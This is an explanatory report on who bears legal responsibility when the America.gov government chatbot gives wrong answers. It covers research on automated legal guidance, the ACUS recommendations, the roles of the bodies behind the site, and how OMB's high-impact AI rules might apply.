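Congress can also pass a private law for one person or a small group. The Court gave the example of servicemen who joined the wrong retirement plan because of bad advice and got their money back this way. Congress seems very unlikely to do this for a family that lost a few months of food benefits.

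### What research on earlier government tools found

Law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied how federal agencies use software to explain the law. They covered the Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks users a series of set questions, and Emma, which answers immigration questions. In *Automated Agencies* (2023), they reported that Emma had responded to more than 35 million inquiries.

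They found that such tools can present unsettled law as clear and leave out exceptions. The tax assistant sometimes told people they could take a deduction they weren't entitled to, and sometimes told them they couldn't take one they were entitled to. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automating Federal Agencies*, blame yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense is necessary for the taxpayer's business. Courts can disagree about what "necessary" means, but the user has to pick an answer and then gets a result stated as certain.

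A taxpayer who follows a wrong result from an automated tool may owe the unpaid tax and a penalty for the position the tool recommended. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) uses "simplexity" to mean presenting complex law as if it were simple. Some simplification is unavoidable, since few people would read the tax code. Blank and Osofsky's more serious complaint is that the user carries the risk when the simplification is wrong.

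Officials responsible for the tools weren't very worried about this. *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, an essay by the two professors in The Regulatory Review, reports that officials maintained the public was not relying on the tools, or shouldn't be, because the tools offered "information" and not law. This is a poor defence of a service whose purpose is to tell people what to do. People without a lawyer often have no other guidance, so the tool's answer may decide what they do.

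The people running the tools mostly had technical or project-management backgrounds, and agency lawyers were often unsure how the software produced its answers. Agencies tended to judge the tools by user satisfaction surveys, which miss errors that users don't notice. The risk may be similar at America.gov. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Improves our Nation Through Better Design* (2025) describes the National Design Studio's mission as improving the usability and appearance of government services. Lawyers may have reviewed the chatbot, but officials haven't described any such review.

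The research, which ran from 2019 to 2023, is a better guide to legal risk than to America.gov's error rate. In a 2025 review on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, Lawrence Zelenak pointed out that the tax assistant is a decision tree and that Emma works much like a specialised Google search. Neither wrote original text. A language model can ask follow-up questions and explain an exception in ordinary words, so it may well oversimplify less. But unlike a decision tree, it can also invent a rule or give different answers to two people in the same position.

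### What the Administrative Conference recommended

The two professors did much of this work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. Its members adopted 20 recommendations in June 2022, which agencies are free to ignore.

ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies let users get a written, time-stamped record of their conversation. America.gov promises not to save conversations, which is good for privacy but leaves the user with the only copy. The builders could do both by adding a button that downloads a dated record to the user's device, without keeping a copy on the server. Whether the site offers one is unconfirmed.

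ACUS also wants agencies to keep a public, searchable archive that explains each update to a tool. Blank and Osofsky found no federal agency that published one. Such an archive would have helped explain why America.gov's political answers changed on launch day. When a tool can't answer a question, ACUS recommends connecting the user with a person.

Under the recommendations, agencies should consider whether to protect users from penalties when they follow a tool's answer in good faith, and should announce their position prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers should also tell users so, including in the written record.

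America.gov advises visitors to double-check anything important. This advice is useful, but it omits that they may have no remedy if they act on a wrong answer. It is unconfirmed whether the site's full terms of use cover reliance on the chatbot's answers. A clearer notice might read, "This answer does not bind any agency. You could lose benefits or owe money if it is wrong, so confirm it with the agency before you act." Some people would still ignore it, as British users did with GOV.UK Chat's early warnings.

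In their article, Blank and Osofsky go further than ACUS. They would let users hold an agency to its tool's general statements, which don't depend on what the user entered. For answers that do depend on the user's input, they propose protecting users only from penalties. The distinction is sensible, because a wrong answer to a personal question may come from a fact the user got wrong or left out. Most of America.gov's answers would get only the weaker protection, since the chatbot responds to whatever people type.

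After Richmond, however, an agency can't extend the stronger protection to payments by itself. If a chatbot states the wrong income limit, the agency still has no authority to pay people whose income is above the real one. Congress would have to change the law. Agencies have more freedom over penalties, so that part of the proposal is much more practical.

### Who controls which part of the answer

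According to FedScoop, the executive order makes the GSA, the National Design Studio and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responsible for establishing America.gov. Other agencies own the services behind the site. Google supplies language models for it, and the studio's head says xAI does too.

FedScoop reported that Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, said the site's builders "don't own" the functions behind it. That is true of decisions such as who gets a passport, which the State Department makes and a design team shouldn't be able to overrule. But the chatbot's answers are a separate product. The State Department doesn't write the chatbot's standing instructions or choose its models, so it can't easily fix a wrong answer drawn from a correct page.

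The table below partly relies on inference, because officials haven't published a detailed division of duties.

| Body | What it controls | Errors it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| National Design Studio | The chatbot's design and, most likely, its instructions and filters | Missing follow-up questions, overconfident wording, badly aimed refusals |
| GSA | The site's operation and infrastructure | Outdated stored answers, technical failures |
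| Agency that owns the service | Its web pages and the official decision | Outdated or false pages, wrong decisions |
| Google and xAI | The underlying language models | Some hallucinations and misreadings |
| OMB | Government-wide rules on AI and on connecting services | Weak or unclear duties for agencies |

Suppose the chatbot tells the 20-year-old in the passport example how to renew, and the applicant sends the wrong form, even though the State Department's page correctly explains who can't renew. The language model may have missed the exception, or the retrieval software may never have given it the relevant passage. The studio could have prevented the error by making the chatbot ask the applicant's age. Each organization could blame another in good faith, and the applicant would have no way to find out which was right.

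The simplest approach would be to make one body responsible for receiving complaints about answers and passing them on. The GSA is the natural choice because it operates the site, whatever it later agrees with the studio or the suppliers. Users shouldn't need to know whether retrieval or the language model failed in order to complain.

The suppliers owe their duties mainly to the government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the administration's purchasing rules as a way to give Americans "reliable, objective information". But those rules work through contracts to which America.gov users are not parties. A user could try suing Google or xAI directly, but would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, even though the government's instructions and choice of pages had shaped the answer. Without seeing the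 contracts, outsiders also can't tell whether either company has agreed to cover the government's losses from a bad answer.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The main federal rules on agencies' use of AI are in the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a Biden administration memo. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to about a decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and civil society groups. The Trump administration's memo has a single category of "high-impact" AI, while the earlier one had several risk levels (ML Strategies, 2025).

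AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having a human make the final decision doesn't automatically take a system out of the category. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document that they follow seven minimum practices for such systems:

- They must test the AI before release under conditions that reflect real use. An agency without access to the model itself has to test it by asking questions and studying the answers.
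- They must complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and the person accepting the risk signs it.
- They must keep monitoring the system for errors and harm, including after changes to the AI or its data.
- They must train the staff who operate the system and act on its output.
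- They must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a way to limit serious harm if the system fails.
- They must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- They must let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

If a high-impact system doesn't follow these practices, the agency has to safely stop using the system's AI functions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after concluding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to review each waiver every year.

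The duty to sign the impact assessment may be the most useful of these for settling who is responsible. Many bodies are involved in America.gov, but if a named official has accepted the risk, it would be hard to say only that somebody else owns the service.

### Is America.gov high-impact?

How the government classes America.gov is unconfirmed. One can reasonably argue that the question box isn't high-impact today, because a footnote in the memo refers to an "agency action or decision" and the chatbot doesn't decide whether anyone gets a benefit or a passport. A parent who gives up on SNAP after a wrong "no" from the chatbot has made an important decision because of the AI, but an agency didn't make that decision.

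This leaves a large gap in the memo. A family wrongly denied by an agency's AI would get human review and an appeal, but a family that doesn't apply because of a wrong answer may get neither, even though it loses the same money.

Some subjects could still bring the chatbot under the rules. Mondaq reports that the memo presumes AI to be high-impact when it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, or the allocation of care in public insurance. Officials could argue that a chatbot explaining a health agency's page does none of this, but that argument is more convincing for a question about vaccine policy than for one about which symptoms need urgent care. If an official concludes that a use in one of the presumed categories isn't high-impact, the official must put the reasons in writing and the agency must publish a summary.

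The case for a high-impact label will be stronger if AI helps to process applications. If AI checks the photographs and videos that first-time passport applicants submit, and a passport agent usually accepts its result, the AI could be a principal basis for the decision even though the agent makes it. If ordinary software only checks that a form is complete and the agent examines the evidence independently, the rules probably don't apply. Officials haven't explained how much of the passport pilot uses AI.

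The memo exempts pilots from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. America.gov's question box would have trouble meeting that test, because it opened to the whole public on its first day. The passport pilot might meet it, since it has a fixed end date and admits only certain groups.

The memo's definition of "agency" includes the Executive Office of the President, so the studio's place in the White House shouldn't by itself exempt the project. Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. An America.gov entry that gave its classification and the reasons for it would answer much of this question. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a user can't sue an agency for skipping a test.

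### The promise of accurate "super intelligence"

Section 2(e) of the order that created America.gov promises that the "super intelligence" used with the site will be accurate, reliable and transparent. Here the phrase means any AI, although it usually refers to AI far more capable than people. Bureaucracy Times explains that the related Executive Order 14434 makes "super intelligence", or "SI", the executive branch's new name for AI. That order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition and uses the existing statutory definition of AI in the meantime.

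The new name therefore doesn't appear to exempt America.gov from OMB's memo, which also relies on a statutory definition. But the name could confuse the public. Someone who reads that a government site runs on super intelligence may be less inclined to check its answers, even though the site recommends doing so.

Officials could make the promise meaningful by publishing an error rate for common questions. A user who gets a wrong answer probably can't enforce the promise in court, as is usual with executive orders. The promise also couldn't authorise a payment that Congress hasn't authorised.

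However, oversight bodies could use it as a standard. It is unconfirmed whether Congress, an inspector general or a court has opened an inquiry into America.gov's answers. The GSA's inspector general could examine how the agency tests and operates the site. The Executive Office of the President has no inspector general, so scrutiny of the studio would depend more on congressional committees and GAO. Any of them could start by asking for the pre-launch test results, the supplier contracts and the name of the official who approved the release.
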